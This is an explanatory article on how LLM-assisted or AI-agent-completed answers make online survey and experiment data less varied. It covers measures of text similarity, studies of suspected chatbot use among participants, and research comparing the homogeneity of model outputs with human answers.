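# AI-written answers in human-subjects research: why they are less varied and how they distort results

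## Why can good answers be bad data?

Human-subjects research collects data on what people believe, how they choose and how they explain themselves. Much of it now takes place online, where participants complete questionnaires or experiments at home for a small payment. Since ChatGPT came out in late 2022, participants have been able to pass some of that work to a large language model (LLM), a program trained on large amounts of text to write replies to requests. An assisted answer is one that an LLM wrote, supplied or reworked, in whole or in part. Assisted answers are often clear, relevant and well argued, but they also tend to resemble one another more than answers that people write alone. A study of human opinion that collects many of them may therefore partly record patterns in a model's output.

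### How an online study works

An online research platform recruits people and pays them to take part in studies. The researcher builds a questionnaire, posts it on the platform with a fixed payment and states who may take part, for instance adults living in the United States. Participants choose a study and submit their answers, and the researcher either approves the submission, which releases the payment, or rejects it. Rejection is rare. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) matched participants' chat histories with their records on the platform Prolific. About 1% of submissions had help from ChatGPT, and researchers had approved 99.6% of these, compared with 99.7% of ordinary submissions. Participants still have reason to fear a rejection, because many researchers admit only people with a high approval rate.

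This literature often mentions two platforms, Mechanical Turk and Prolific. Amazon launched Mechanical Turk in 2005 as a marketplace for small jobs such as labelling data, transcribing audio and answering surveys. The Next Web's *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI* (2026) puts the usual pay at a few cents a job and the workforce at more than 500,000, though the workforce figure comes from Amazon's documentation and is not a recent count. Amazon closed the service permanently on September 30, 2026, according to its *Mechanical Turk is no longer available* (2026). Prolific caters to academic researchers, and Sehgal and colleagues counted about 168,000 active participants on it in the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada. The company checks participants' identity documents. It also credits researchers with double the cost of any submission that its software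 identifies as an AI agent's work, according to Prolific's *What is the 100% Human Guarantee?* That guarantee concerns AI agents, not verified humans who paste in a paragraph from ChatGPT.

Online studies appeal to academics because they are fast and cheap. Anders, Buder and colleagues (2026), in *How online studies must increase their defences against AI*, note that psychologists, sociologists and political scientists now routinely reach large and diverse samples quickly, without a laboratory. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, designed a survey about drones and privacy to be typical of their field, and paid $1.25 for the five-minute version and $2.50 for one twice as long.

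Like most surveys, theirs mixed fixed-choice and open-ended questions. In a fixed-choice question, participants pick an option or a point on a scale, which makes answers easy to count but limits them to what the researcher thought of in advance. Open-ended questions let participants answer in their own words and can bring up reasons nobody anticipated. They also take more effort to answer, which makes them an obvious place to use a chatbot, though participants consult chatbots on fixed-choice questions too.

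### Quality and variety

Some tasks on these platforms need only one good answer. If a company wants to know whether a photograph shows a bicycle, or wants a sentence translated into French, disagreement between workers is mostly error, and a common remedy is to ask several people and keep the majority's answer. An LLM that gives every worker the same correct label does no harm in these tasks and may well help. A study of opinions, however, needs to record how people disagree.

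Suppose a town council asks ten residents what it should do with an empty lot beside the library, and why. Those who answer on their own write things like "parking, you can never find a space on Saturdays". If some of them paste the question into a chatbot instead, it recommends a community garden each time, in slightly different words, with remarks about shade, benches and neighbours getting to know one another.

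| Proposal | Nobody uses an LLM | Four residents use one | All ten use one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parking | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Playground | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Community garden | 1 | 5 | 10 |
| Bus shelter | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Leave it alone | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Sell it | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| No opinion | 1 | 0 | 0 |

A reviewer who reads the ten garden answers one by one will find each on topic, reasoned, correctly spelled and long enough, and might give them all five out of five for quality. But the council will wrongly conclude from them that every resident wants a garden, when only one in ten does. Four AI users are enough to make the garden the most common answer.

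No single answer in that last column is wrong, and a resident could have written any of them, but the set has too much homogeneity, meaning the answers are too alike. A reviewer who grades each answer separately cannot detect this. Recruiting more people does not help either, because a thousand such answers would show the same false consensus with a smaller margin of error. The average can also be correct even when the variation is lost. If five people choose 1 on a five-point scale and five choose 5, ten answers of 3 would have the same mean, even though none of those people chose 3.

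One question in Xu and Malkin's survey was "If you could have dinner with anyone, who would it be?" Of the 46 participants they suspected of using an LLM, 16 chose a scientist, and six of those chose Alan Turing. Only one of the other 153 participants chose a scientist. Turing is a good answer, and it looks odd only when several participants give it. Xu and Malkin inferred LLM use from copy-and-paste records and participants' own admissions, so some of the 46 may not have used an LLM.

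How much this matters depends on the study. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work*, suggest that researchers ask whether they want data representative of human behaviour, preferences and opinions, and if so, whether the diversity of the responses is important. They expect the most damage where both answers are yes. They also warn against equating LLM use with cheating, since it could benefit some studies.

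### What the older checks catch

Researchers worried about bad online data long before LLMs, but their concern was careless participants. *More than just noise* defines careless responding as failing to read or adequately process the questions, so that the answers do not reflect where the person stands. *The effectiveness of warning statements in reducing careless responding* (Brühlmann, Memeti and colleagues, 2024) cites estimates that range from 3% to almost 50% of online participants. Platforms that pay a fixed amount per task give participants a motive to rush, because rushing earns them more per hour.

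The checks are based on that picture of bad data. *Systems Perspective of Amazon Mechanical Turk for Organizational Research* describes instructed items ("select strongly disagree for this item"), bogus items ("All my friends are mermaids"), and screening for people who answer implausibly fast or tick the same column throughout. Douglas, Ewell and Brauer (2023), in *Data quality in online human-subjects research*, told participants to leave one text box empty and offered "red-blue colorblindness", which does not exist, as an answer to a question about colour vision. Until recently, the best practice for catching bots was to have participants justify an answer in their own words. Automated scripts could tick boxes, but researchers expected to spot their prose easily, according to *Detecting the corruption of online questionnaires by artificial intelligence*.

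All of this assumes that a lack of effort leaves traces, such as a missed instruction or two words where the question called for two sentences. But a participant who pastes a question into an LLM without reading it gets back text that follows the instructions, stays on topic and runs to a decent length. In the example of the empty lot, a reviewer who discards the weakest answers loses the one from the tired resident who typed "parking" and keeps the ones proposing gardens. Lin (2026), in *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research*, argues that the old rule of thumb, "Careful, coherent responding is good data", has stopped being reliable after two decades of use.

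In Xu and Malkin's survey, suspected LLM users wrote a median of 31 words on one open-ended question, against 12 for everyone else, and two raters judged their answers more polished and more detailed. The suspected users were no faster than the others, so a filter for hasty participants would have missed them. *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* (Asher, Gold and colleagues, 2026) compared what participants typed with what they submitted. Participants who submitted text they could not have typed outperformed the others by up to 1.5 standard deviations, a very large gap.

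The older checks still catch some suspected chatbot users. In Xu and Malkin's study, 67.4% of suspected users passed a multiple-choice comprehension question, compared with 90.9% of the other participants, even though ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all answered it correctly when the researchers tried them. Asher and colleagues also found that the participants they flagged answered questionnaire scales less consistently. Xu and Malkin guess that people use a chatbot for the text boxes and carelessly click through the rest themselves. That seems plausible, but 41 of the 46 suspected users came from Mechanical Turk and 145 of the 153 others came from Prolific, so part of the difference in pass rates may be due to the platforms. A check for careless clicking also won't catch someone who gives the chatbot the multiple-choice questions too.

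### How AI enters a study

Pasting in an AI-written paragraph is only one way language models can affect a study's answers. Rilla, Werner and colleagues, a group based mainly at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development in Berlin, sort the possibilities into partial mediation, full delegation and spillover in *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025).

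In partial mediation, a person takes part in the study but uses an LLM for some of the work, such as translating the instructions, smoothing the grammar, suggesting ideas, advising on how to earn the most in an economic game, or writing the answer outright. Researchers disagree about how harmful the milder uses are. Xu and Malkin hold that help with editing would not affect a study's results but is hard to distinguish from wholesale generation. Rilla and colleagues think that even well-meant help can introduce distortions that nobody can separate out afterwards. The harm largely depends on what the study measures. Corrected spelling makes no difference if the council only counts proposals, but it removes the data a linguist would need to study how residents write.

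In full delegation, an AI agent, a program that can operate a web browser, completes the whole study with little or no human involvement. It reads the consent form, clicks through the pages and answers both kinds of question, and it can hand control back to its owner when it meets a test meant to block bots. One person can run such agents in many studies at once. Experiments face an added risk because the experimenter gives randomly chosen groups different versions of a task and attributes any difference in their answers to the version. If an agent's answers vary between versions because of patterns in its training data, the experimenter may report an effect that has nothing to do with people. Rilla and colleagues see a gradual increase in automation from partial mediation to full delegation, with no sharp line between them.

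Spillover can occur even when no AI is involved in the study. In anticipatory spillover, people change their behaviour because they expect AI to be present. For example, someone playing a trust game for money may suspect that the other player is a chatbot and cooperate less. Rilla and colleagues also describe residual spillover, where earlier contact with LLMs has changed how a person writes or thinks (or has made them avoid phrases that sound like a chatbot), and normative spillover, where using an LLM comes to seem acceptable because everyone does it. Software that looks for machine-written text can't detect anticipatory spillover, since a human wrote every word, and conspicuous warnings about bots may make the problem worse.

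The classification is conceptual, and the paper offers its own data only as illustration. In a pilot study on Prolific, 45% of participants copied or pasted something on a page with an open-ended question. The 2025 text describes "evidently LLM-mediated responses in up to 45% of submissions". The later journal version, *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* (2026), says more carefully that the copying and pasting suggests potential cases. This caution is right, because people also copy and paste for other reasons. More tellingly, in the main study, which had stronger safeguards, a few participants who had passed the bot tests and had not pasted anything gave identical nonsensical answers, so only comparing answers could have exposed them.

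Synthetic respondents are a separate matter, because researchers openly use LLMs in place of human participants and know where the answers came from. They often assign each LLM respondent an age, an occupation and a political leaning, then survey the group, which is often called a silicon sample. The Straits Times' *AI and the new Mechanical Turk* (2026) describes a new industry around the practice. With an assisted or fully delegated answer, the researcher has paid for a human answer and usually cannot tell that AI was used.

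### From a side remark to a finding

The worry that study participants were using LLMs took shape in June 2023, when Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, reran an older task on Mechanical Turk. They paid workers $1 to condense the abstract of a medical paper into about 100 words. The original researchers had used the task to study how information gets lost when people summarise, so even a faithful machine summary would have defeated the purpose. From 46 summaries by 44 workers, the 2023 team estimated that a third to nearly half involved an LLM. The sample was small, and the task suits a chatbot unusually well. The team also pointed out that researchers who test synthetic respondents need real human answers for comparison, and buy them on these same platforms. They mentioned sameness only in passing, when they took their detection software's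 99% accuracy on test summaries as a sign that ChatGPT's summaries lacked diversity.

A larger team that included all three returned to the task on Prolific and published its article in the magazine *Communications of the ACM* in March 2025. This time Veselovsky and colleagues measured both the quality of the summaries and how similar they were to each other. The summaries that their software labelled as LLM-written kept more of the essential keywords from the original abstracts but were also more alike.

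## How much more alike are AI-assisted answers than human ones?

Veselovsky and colleagues reported a homogeneity score of 45.6% for the summaries they judged to be LLM-written and 27.1% for the rest. Whether that difference is large depends on what the percentages measure. Researchers score the similarity of texts in several ways, which can give different results for the same texts.

### Measuring sameness

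Most of the measures work on pairs. The researcher picks a way to score how similar two texts are, applies it to every pair in the set and takes the average. Here are three possible answers to the town council's question about the empty lot:

- "build a community garden"
- "build a parking lot"
- "somewhere to grow vegetables"

The simplest approach is to count shared words. Jaccard similarity is the number of distinct words that appear in both texts, divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. The garden and parking answers share "build" and "a" and use six distinct words in total, so they score 2/6, or 0.33. The vegetable answer shares no words with the other two, so it scores 0 with each.

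Rouge-L finds the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, even with other words in between, and compares its length with the length of the texts. For the garden and parking answers, that sequence is "build a", two words out of four, so the score is 0.50.

Both measures rate the garden and parking lot answers as the most similar pair, although they are rival proposals. They give the garden and vegetable answers a similarity of zero, although these are nearly the same idea. Embeddings are meant to fix this. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning, so texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Real embeddings contain hundreds of numbers, few of which have an obvious interpretation, but suppose there are only two, one for plants and one for construction. The garden answer might get (4, 3), the parking answer (0, 5) and the vegetable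 answer (5, 0).

Cosine similarity measures how closely two embeddings point in the same direction. It equals the sum of the products of their matching numbers, divided by the product of their lengths. An embedding's length is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers, which is 5 for all three here. The garden and vegetable answers have a similarity of (4×5 + 3×0) / (5×5) = 0.80.

| Pair | Jaccard | Rouge-L | Cosine |
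|---|---|---|---|
| Garden and parking lot | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Garden and vegetables | 0 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Parking lot and vegetables | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average of the pairs | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.47 |

The garden and the vegetables are now the closest pair. The averages also differ a lot, even though the answers are the same, so a similarity score is informative only when compared with another set's score on the same measure.

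BERTScore compares meaning word by word. A language model gives each word an embedding that depends on the words around it. The software matches every word in one text with the closest word in the other and averages how close the matches are, so "vegetables" can count as a partial match for "garden". Raw BERTScores tend to bunch near the top of the scale because even unrelated sentences contain words that roughly match. A gap of a few points can therefore be meaningful.

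Padmakumar and He (2023), in *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?*, used pairwise similarity to define a homogenisation score. They hired 38 writers to produce short argumentative essays, some with an LLM suggesting how to continue and some without. An essay's score is its average similarity to the other essays on the same topic:

hom(d) = (sum of sim(d, d′) over all other essays d′ on the topic) / (n − 1)

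Here n is the number of essays on the topic, and sim can be any measure of similarity between two texts. Padmakumar and He used Rouge-L and BERTScore. The score for a whole set is the average over its essays. With Rouge-L, the garden and parking answers each get (0.50 + 0) / 2 = 0.25 and the vegetable answer gets 0, so the set scores 0.17, the same as the average over pairs. The individual scores are useful for identifying outliers. Comparing only essays on the same topic matters because essays about school and essays about screen time would differ whoever wrote them.

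Another approach measures repetition across a whole collection instead of comparing pairs. Padmakumar and He divided the number of different phrases in all the essays by the total number of phrases, and did the same for the essays' main points. The three answers about the lot contain 12 words, 10 of them different, for a ratio of 0.83. The ratio falls as a collection grows, because later answers reuse more of the earlier words, so it works best for comparing collections of similar size.

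*Detecting the Use of Generative AI in Crowdsourced Surveys* (2025) describes a method that measures how similar participants' answers are to LLM answers, rather than to each other's. LLMs answer the survey's questions under several prompts, and each participant's score is the highest cosine similarity between their answer and any of the LLM answers. A high score suggests that the participant may have used an LLM, but a few participants could score high while the full set of answers stayed varied. Researchers disagree about how similar two texts must be to count as the same answer.

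### The measured differences

Three studies scored texts written with an LLM, or suspected of it, against other texts on the same question.

| Texts | Measure | Without an LLM, or not suspected | With an LLM, or suspected | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries of medical abstracts (Veselovsky and colleagues) | Rouge-L | 27.1% | 45.6% | 68% |
| The same summaries | BERTScore | 87.4 | 91.4 | 5% |
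| Survey answers about drones (Xu and Malkin) | Jaccard | 0.099 | 0.125 | 26% |
| The same answers | Cosine | 0.347 | 0.535 | 54% |
| Main points of essays (Padmakumar and He) | Rouge-L | 0.1536 | 0.1660 | 8% |

The difference goes in the same direction in every row, but its size ranges from 5% to 68%. Some of that range comes from the measures, as the two rows on the same summaries show. The rest comes from the tasks, how much of the text an LLM wrote, and how the researchers sorted the texts into groups.

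### Summaries that were better and more alike

Veselovsky and colleagues analysed the content of summaries from 720 people on Prolific, each of whom summarised one of 16 medical abstracts. They compared only summaries of the same abstract. On average, two LLM-labelled summaries shared a sequence of words equal to nearly half their length, compared with about a quarter for two human-labelled summaries. Some overlap was almost inevitable even between human summaries, because people who summarise the same trial need many of the same terms.

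The team measured the quality of the summaries by keyword retention rather than by asking judges to grade them. The designers of the original task had introduced this measure in 2019. They marked the essential words in each abstract, which described the medical study's participants, intervention and outcome. The share of these words kept in a summary correlated strongly with human ratings of its quality. LLM-labelled summaries kept 40.1% of them and human-labelled summaries 31.2%.

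Keyword retention favours copying, since a writer who rephrases a sentence may lose a marked word. In the team's smaller first study, long copied passages appeared mainly in the human-labelled summaries. Five shared more than half their text with the abstract, while none of the LLM-labelled ones shared more than 40%. The keyword score therefore probably understates how good the LLM summaries were. Copying may also have narrowed the gap in similarity, because people who copy sentences from the same abstract end up with matching text.

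Some of the extra similarity among AI-assisted answers may just be accuracy, since any two good summaries of a drug trial will mention the drug, the patients and the result. Accuracy explains less of the similarity in answers to opinion questions, which have no source text.

The labels are a bigger problem, because nobody observed which summaries an LLM had written. Veselovsky and colleagues trained a classifier, a program that sorts texts into groups, on summaries that people wrote before ChatGPT and summaries that the team generated with ChatGPT and GPT-4. On held-back texts of known origin, its precision (the share of flagged texts that belong in the group) was above 99%, and its recall (the share of the group that it flags) was above 96.5%. The classifier also gave the LLM label to 55% of the first study's summaries where participants had copied and pasted, compared with 9% of the others,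 although it did not use copy-paste records.

Raw ChatGPT output is easier to recognise than a summary that a participant has edited, however, so the error rate on the real submissions was probably higher. The errors probably weren't random either. The classifier selects texts that resemble typical ChatGPT summaries, so it may miss an LLM summary in an unusual style and wrongly flag a person who writes like ChatGPT. Both mistakes make the LLM group look more uniform than it is, whereas random errors would mix the two groups together and make the gap look smaller. The team did find a similar difference in keyword retention when they instead grouped the summaries by participants' own admissions and by signs of LLM use such as impossibly fast completion.

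The 720 participants had been randomly assigned to different versions of the task, some of which discouraged LLM use. Asking people not to use an LLM and showing them the abstract as an image cut estimated use from 27.6% to 15.9%. But none of the measures made the summaries significantly more varied, which seems to conflict with the gap in variety between AI-assisted and human answers.

This is less surprising than it sounds. Suppose two summaries are unusually alike only when an LLM wrote both. At 27.6% use, that applies to about 7.6% of pairs (0.276 × 0.276), and at 15.9% to about 2.5%. Since the gap between the groups is 18.5 points, this drop in use would lower average similarity by less than one point. Each version of the task had about 80 participants spread over 16 abstracts, or roughly five summaries per abstract, which is far too few to detect such a change reliably. For the same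 reason, researchers would struggle to spot AI use from the average similarity of a whole dataset, which would barely change even if a quarter of the answers were assisted.

### Opinions about social groups

Researchers can avoid the labelling problem by generating the LLM answers themselves. *AI-Generated Survey Responses Could Make Research Less Accurate* (Zulkey, 2024) describes a study by Simone Zhang, Janet Xu and AJ Alvero that did this. They took open-ended answers from three studies that had used high-quality samples before ChatGPT came out, so people had almost certainly written them without an LLM. They compared these with LLM answers to the same questions, which were simulated rather than submitted by participants.

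The simulated answers were more alike than the human ones and more positive, particularly on sensitive questions about social groups. People tended to write about Black Americans, Democrats and Republicans in concrete and emotional terms, and used more dehumanising language than the LLMs, whose answers were consistently more neutral and abstract.

The two findings are probably connected. If people's feelings about a group run from hostile to warm, and a model never writes anything hostile, its answers will cover less of the range and be warmer on average. This is worse for a researcher than a loss of variety alone, because the average is also wrong. In Janet Xu's example, a company that surveys its workers about diversity might conclude from pleasant answers that discrimination is not a problem. Xu also told Zulkey that human survey answers usually contain "some amount of snark", and that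 a colleague first became suspicious because the answers to one survey were so long, tidy and nice.

Simulated answers depend on what the researchers typed into the model, and participants may type something else. In the same team's survey, the most common reason participants gave for using LLMs was that they needed help expressing their thoughts, which suggests that many already had thoughts to express. Janet Xu distinguishes between using an LLM to sharpen an opinion and borrowing its description of what people in general think, which worries her more. If most participants only want help with wording, answers written entirely by a model will exaggerate how alike real assisted answers are.

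In *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys*, Wang, Mamaev and Leckie (2026) simulated these uses separately with three surveys from before 2020. When an LLM answered from the question alone, its answers were about twice as long as people's. When it revised a person's answer, the researchers instructed it to keep the opinions and concrete details, so mainly the style changed. They also had an LLM imitate individual respondents through a whole survey, using a profile of each person's style and habits. In a survey of PhD students, an imitated respondent's answers varied in length only about half as much, relative to their average length, as a real respondent's.

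### What suspected users submitted

Researchers who study real participants don't have to guess at prompts, but they do have to guess who used an LLM. In one survey question, Xu and Malkin asked how drone operators should handle the data they collect, then sorted the answers by theme. Suspected LLM users mentioned a median of four themes, compared with one for the other participants, yet the suspected users' answers were more alike.

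The two results are compatible. Four people who each name a different concern produce a set of four concerns, and so do four chatbot answers that each list the same four, but the chatbot answers are interchangeable. The chatbot lists also don't match people's priorities. Wanting the data deleted was mentioned in 29.6% of the ordinary answers and 11.1% of the suspected AI answers.

The gap in cosine similarity was much wider than the gap in shared words. The scales aren't strictly comparable, but this is what one would expect if a model makes the same points in different words each time. If so, a search for duplicated sentences won't find much.

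Length may account for some of the gap. The suspected answers were more than twice as long, and an answer that covers four themes has more chances to share a subject with another answer. Huang, Sepulvado and colleagues (2024) also point out in *LLMs Do Not Respond like Survey Respondents* that people give short and fairly homogeneous responses to most open-ended questions. If two residents each type "parking", their answers have a similarity of 1 on every measure. When most people would answer a question in a word or two, using an LLM might make the answers only slightly more alike, or even less alike.

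As an attention check, Xu and Malkin asked participants, "What's the shape of a red ball?" Of the suspected LLM users, 80.4% described it as a sphere or spherical, while 68.6% of the others said "round" or "circle". Answers within each group were mostly alike, but the two groups differed in word choice and length. About 41% of suspected users wrote more than one word, compared with 6% of the rest. On the question about a dinner guest, where people have real preferences, the groups differed in content. Nearly 40% of the unsuspected participants named someone close to them, such as a relative who had died, and 19% named a performer. Among the 46 suspected users, 28.3% named someone close to them and only one named a performer.

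The suspected users also answered six of nine fixed-choice questions differently. They were more likely to say they had flown a drone and more comfortable with one capturing their image in a bedroom. They were also less supportive of strict rules on data. An LLM may have chosen these answers, but careless clicking seems more likely to explain the reports of drone flying, because random clicks make rare experiences look more common.

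Most of the suspected LLM users came from Mechanical Turk and most of the other participants from Prolific, so comparing people within each platform would help. But only eight Mechanical Turk participants were not suspected, and only five Prolific participants were suspected. About 41% of the Mechanical Turk participants in the standard version of the survey had closely related internet addresses, which Xu and Malkin take as a possible sign of coordination. One person who fills in a survey from several accounts will produce similar answers with or without an LLM.

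Asher and colleagues recorded keystrokes from 928 participants in three studies between May and July 2025, all on Prolific. They flagged anyone who pasted text or typed far too few characters for the length of the answer, then checked each flagged answer by hand to see whether the participant could have typed it. These checks are good evidence that the text came from elsewhere, though it could have come from another person. Flagged participants were more than twice as likely as others to share a location with someone else in the study, which may again mean shared accounts or connections routed through the same server.

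This team's main findings about the answers concern their scores and consistency, not how similar they are to one another. The flagged participants scored up to 1.5 standard deviations higher than the others. If scores follow a bell curve, a lead of 1.5 puts their average above about 93% of the others. They were also less consistent on questionnaire scales, which ask about one trait in several ways, so that someone who agrees with "I enjoy parties" should usually disagree with "I avoid crowds". The same people can therefore make a dataset's written answers more uniform and its scale responses noisier.

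*An Investigation on How AI-Generated Responses Affect Software Engineering Surveys* (2025) quotes answers from participants who were asked to describe a specific situation at work. One began, "At work, I was tasked with optimizing a Python script", and went on to discuss large CSV files, a common format for tables of data. Another had been "tasked with automating a data-cleaning pipeline", also for CSV files. It is hard to believe that two people describing their own experiences would word them so similarly, even though many programmers work with such files.

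### Would the same people have answered differently anyway?

Participants choose whether to use an LLM, and users differ from non-users. In the survey that Zulkey describes, people who were new to Prolific, male, Black, Republican or college-educated were more likely to report using AI for help with writing. Veselovsky and colleagues found more use among younger participants and among people who often used ChatGPT in daily life. Sehgal and colleagues, who could see their participants' chat histories, traced 64% of assisted submissions to 5% of the workers they observed.

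If participants who use LLMs have more in common with one another than participants in general do, their answers would be somewhat alike even without AI. Their unassisted answers might also have been worse than average, if people turn to a chatbot when a question confuses or bores them. In that case, comparing users with non-users would understate how much the LLM improved their writing. None of the comparisons between suspected users and other participants can separate the LLM's effect from these existing differences, however accurate the detection. Simulations can't either, because they have no users.

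Comparing the same people with and without AI avoids this problem. In the study by Padmakumar and He, each writer completed sessions of three essays: one alone, one with suggestions from GPT-3 and one with suggestions from InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained on human feedback. The order and topics were random. The essays written with InstructGPT were more alike than those written alone, and differences between kinds of people cannot explain the increase. It was statistically significant, but at 8% it was much smaller than the gap between the two groups of medical summaries.

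This effect may be smaller than the gaps in the other studies because InstructGPT contributed only about a third of the text, while a survey participant can paste in a whole answer. The writers had to request suggestions at least five times per essay but could reject them all. The experiment is good evidence that AI help makes writing somewhat more alike, but it doesn't show how much of the larger gaps in the other studies AI caused.

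In a setup closer to a real survey, Xu and Malkin randomly assigned 88 student volunteers to answer with or without an LLM before their main study. Random assignment deals with the differences between people, but it also makes some people use an LLM when they might not have chosen to, under conditions unlike those at home. Some students submitted several paragraphs of chatbot text without shortening them, and they did not visit other websites as online participants often do. The researchers concluded that the controlled setting was too different from the online platforms and went back to looking for signs of LLM use among paid participants.

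## Are language models less varied than people, and is the gap growing?

Researchers can also ask many models the same question many times, without involving participants. These tests show how varied the models' answers are and whether it matters which chatbot a participant uses. Researchers can rarely tell from the submitted answers which one a participant used.

Models' answers can be alike in two ways. A single model may give much the same answer to everyone who asks it a question, and different models may give similar answers to each other. Suppose that all ten residents in the example of the empty lot use a chatbot, four of them ChatGPT, three Claude and three Gemini. If each chatbot always suggests the same thing, but the three chatbots' suggestions differ, the council might receive four proposals for a community garden, three for a playground and three for a dog run. Those numbers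 reflect the popularity of the chatbots, not of the proposals, but the council would still see some disagreement. If all the chatbots suggest a garden, the council receives ten proposals for one, however many different chatbots the residents use.

### The Artificial Hivemind

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, tested for both kinds of sameness. They gathered 26,000 open-ended requests that people had typed into a chatbot and used 100 of them as prompts. They tested more than 70 models, and their main results cover 25, each of which answered every prompt 50 times. Models choose each word partly at random, and the researchers used settings that keep most of that randomness, so a model's answers to the same prompt could differ.

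The team compared the answers by the cosine similarity of their embeddings, and treated 0.8 as a high score. In 79% of cases, one model's answers to the same prompt had an average similarity above 0.8. The average between pairs of different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. The researchers also took the 50 most similar of all 1,250 answers to each prompt. These came from about eight models on average, whereas they would all have come from one model if every model had its own distinct answers.

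The paper's main example was the prompt "Write a metaphor involving time". On a chart of the embeddings, the answers from 25 models appeared to form two clusters, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver. The paper won a Best Paper Award at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference, according to the University of Washington's Allen School (2026).

### How similar are two different ideas?

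In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) reanalysed this evidence. They used answers Jiang's team had shared from 43 of the original models and collected 9,000 new answers from 15 other models.

Their main objection is to the baseline, the similarity score to expect from answers that are not especially alike. Jiang's team used pairs of answers to different prompts, which have a median similarity of about 0.11. Such answers can have almost nothing in common, for example a blurb for an invented religion and a paragraph about doubling the oxygen in the air. Any two answers to the same prompt would score higher, whether people or models wrote them, because they share a subject and usually a length and tone.

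A fairer baseline is two answers to the same prompt that express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Schaeffer and colleagues found such pairs in two ways. For 50 prompts, they used an algorithm to group the answers' embeddings and compared answers from different groups. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.72, and 32% passed 0.8. For 15 prompts, they had an LLM label the core idea of each answer. Pairs with different labels had a median similarity of 0.70, and 20% passed 0.8. A pair of answers above the threshold may therefore contain two quite different ideas.

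The 0.8 threshold is still somewhat informative. Jiang and colleagues found that 61.2% of all pairs of answers to the same prompt exceeded it, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. That is 1.9 to 3.1 times the share among pairs with different ideas, as one would expect if many of the pairs share an idea. The stricter baseline may also be slightly too strict for survey research. Because it consists of model answers, it would include any style that models share and people lack, which would hide some of the sameness that a researcher would see in assisted answers.

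The count of eight models also needs a baseline. If it made no difference which model wrote an answer, 50 answers drawn at random from the pool would come from about 22 models. Eight lies between one and 22, but nobody has measured the count that 25 truly varied sources would produce.

The description of two clusters fared worst. When Schaeffer and colleagues had an LLM label what each answer compared time to, the results looked like this:

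| Time compared to | Original answers (43 models) | New answers (15 models) |
|---|---|---|
| A river | 90.2% | 80.5% |
| A weaver or weaving | 3.3% | 13.6% |
| A thief or pickpocket | 4.5% | 16.4% |

The columns can add up to more than 100% because some answers offered several metaphors. Each set has one dominant metaphor and many rarer ones, with no second cluster. In an October 2026 revision, Jiang and colleagues now refer to "visually prominent regions" and say that their reference pairs are not "a matched baseline".

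This correction is hardly reassuring for someone who collects survey answers, because a set in which 80% or 90% of the answers make the same comparison is less varied than one split evenly between two. Much of the tail of less common metaphors also comes from answers that list several for the user to choose from. Of the 617 new answers that settled on a single metaphor, 85.1% used the river. However, time was one of the least varied of the twelve topics that Schaeffer's team tried. Across all twelve, the most common idea accounted for an average of 48% of the answers that the labelling LLM could classify.

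Even the river comparison may not show that models are less varied than people. It is at least as old as the Greek philosopher Heraclitus, and many people might choose it too. Jiang and colleagues collected no human answers to their prompts, so they could not tell whether people would make the same comparison. Schaeffer's team tried to collect some online for three prompts, but did not use the submissions because it suspected that LLMs had written most of them.

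### Comparisons with people

Wenger and Kenett (2025), in *We're Different, We're the Same*, gave three standard creativity tests to LLMs and to 102 participants from Prolific. For the main comparison, they used seven models from seven developers, so that a shared developer could not explain any similarity between the models. In the Alternative Uses Task, the person or model lists creative uses for a common object such as a fork. In Forward Flow, they start with one word and add up to 20 more, each suggested by the one before. In the Divergent Association Task, they list ten nouns that are as unrelated to each other as possible.

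The researchers measured cosine distance, which is 1 minus cosine similarity, so a higher number means more varied answers.

| Test | Average distance between models | Average distance between people |
|---|---|---|
| Alternative Uses Task | 0.459 | 0.738 |
| Forward Flow | 0.534 | 0.835 |
| Divergent Association Task | 0.665 | 0.819 |

On every test, people's answers differed more from one another than the models' answers did. When the researchers scored each answer separately, the models were about as original as people, scoring slightly higher on two tests and slightly lower on Forward Flow. Survey answers written with AI help are also good individually but similar to one another.

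Format explains some of the difference. Models tended to describe uses in longer phrases than people did, and similar phrasing can make embeddings more alike. When Wenger and Kenett kept only single-word uses, the distances were 0.708 for models and 0.850 for people, a gap about half the original size but still large.

Some of the 102 online participants could have used an LLM, which would make the human answers look too uniform. To check, the researchers compared the participants' answers with answers that other teams had collected in person before chatbots became common. The online answers were slightly more varied on two tests and slightly less varied on the Alternative Uses Task, so hidden LLM use probably did not distort the comparison between people and LLMs much.

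*Large language models are homogeneously creative*, published in *PNAS Nexus* in March 2026, also compared five versions of Llama, Meta's family of models, with the seven unrelated models. The average distance was 0.441 within the family and 0.445 between the unrelated models. Many people have a favourite chatbot for creative work, according to Duke University's *LLMs Are Different. LLMs Are the Same*. On this test, switching to another company's model added hardly more variety than switching to another version of the same one. On a different kind of task, *Expressing Social Emotions* (2026) found that models' ratings of emotions correlated at 0.72 with one another but only at 0.47 with people's.

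### One-word answers from 105 models

All the scores so far depend on embeddings. Parikh (2026), in *The One-Word Census*, avoided them by asking for one-word answers, which can be checked for exact matches. The census covered 105 models from more than 20 developers. Each model answered 96 prompts eight times, except for a few that were discontinued before the list of prompts was complete. Nearly all the prompts took the form "Name a tree".

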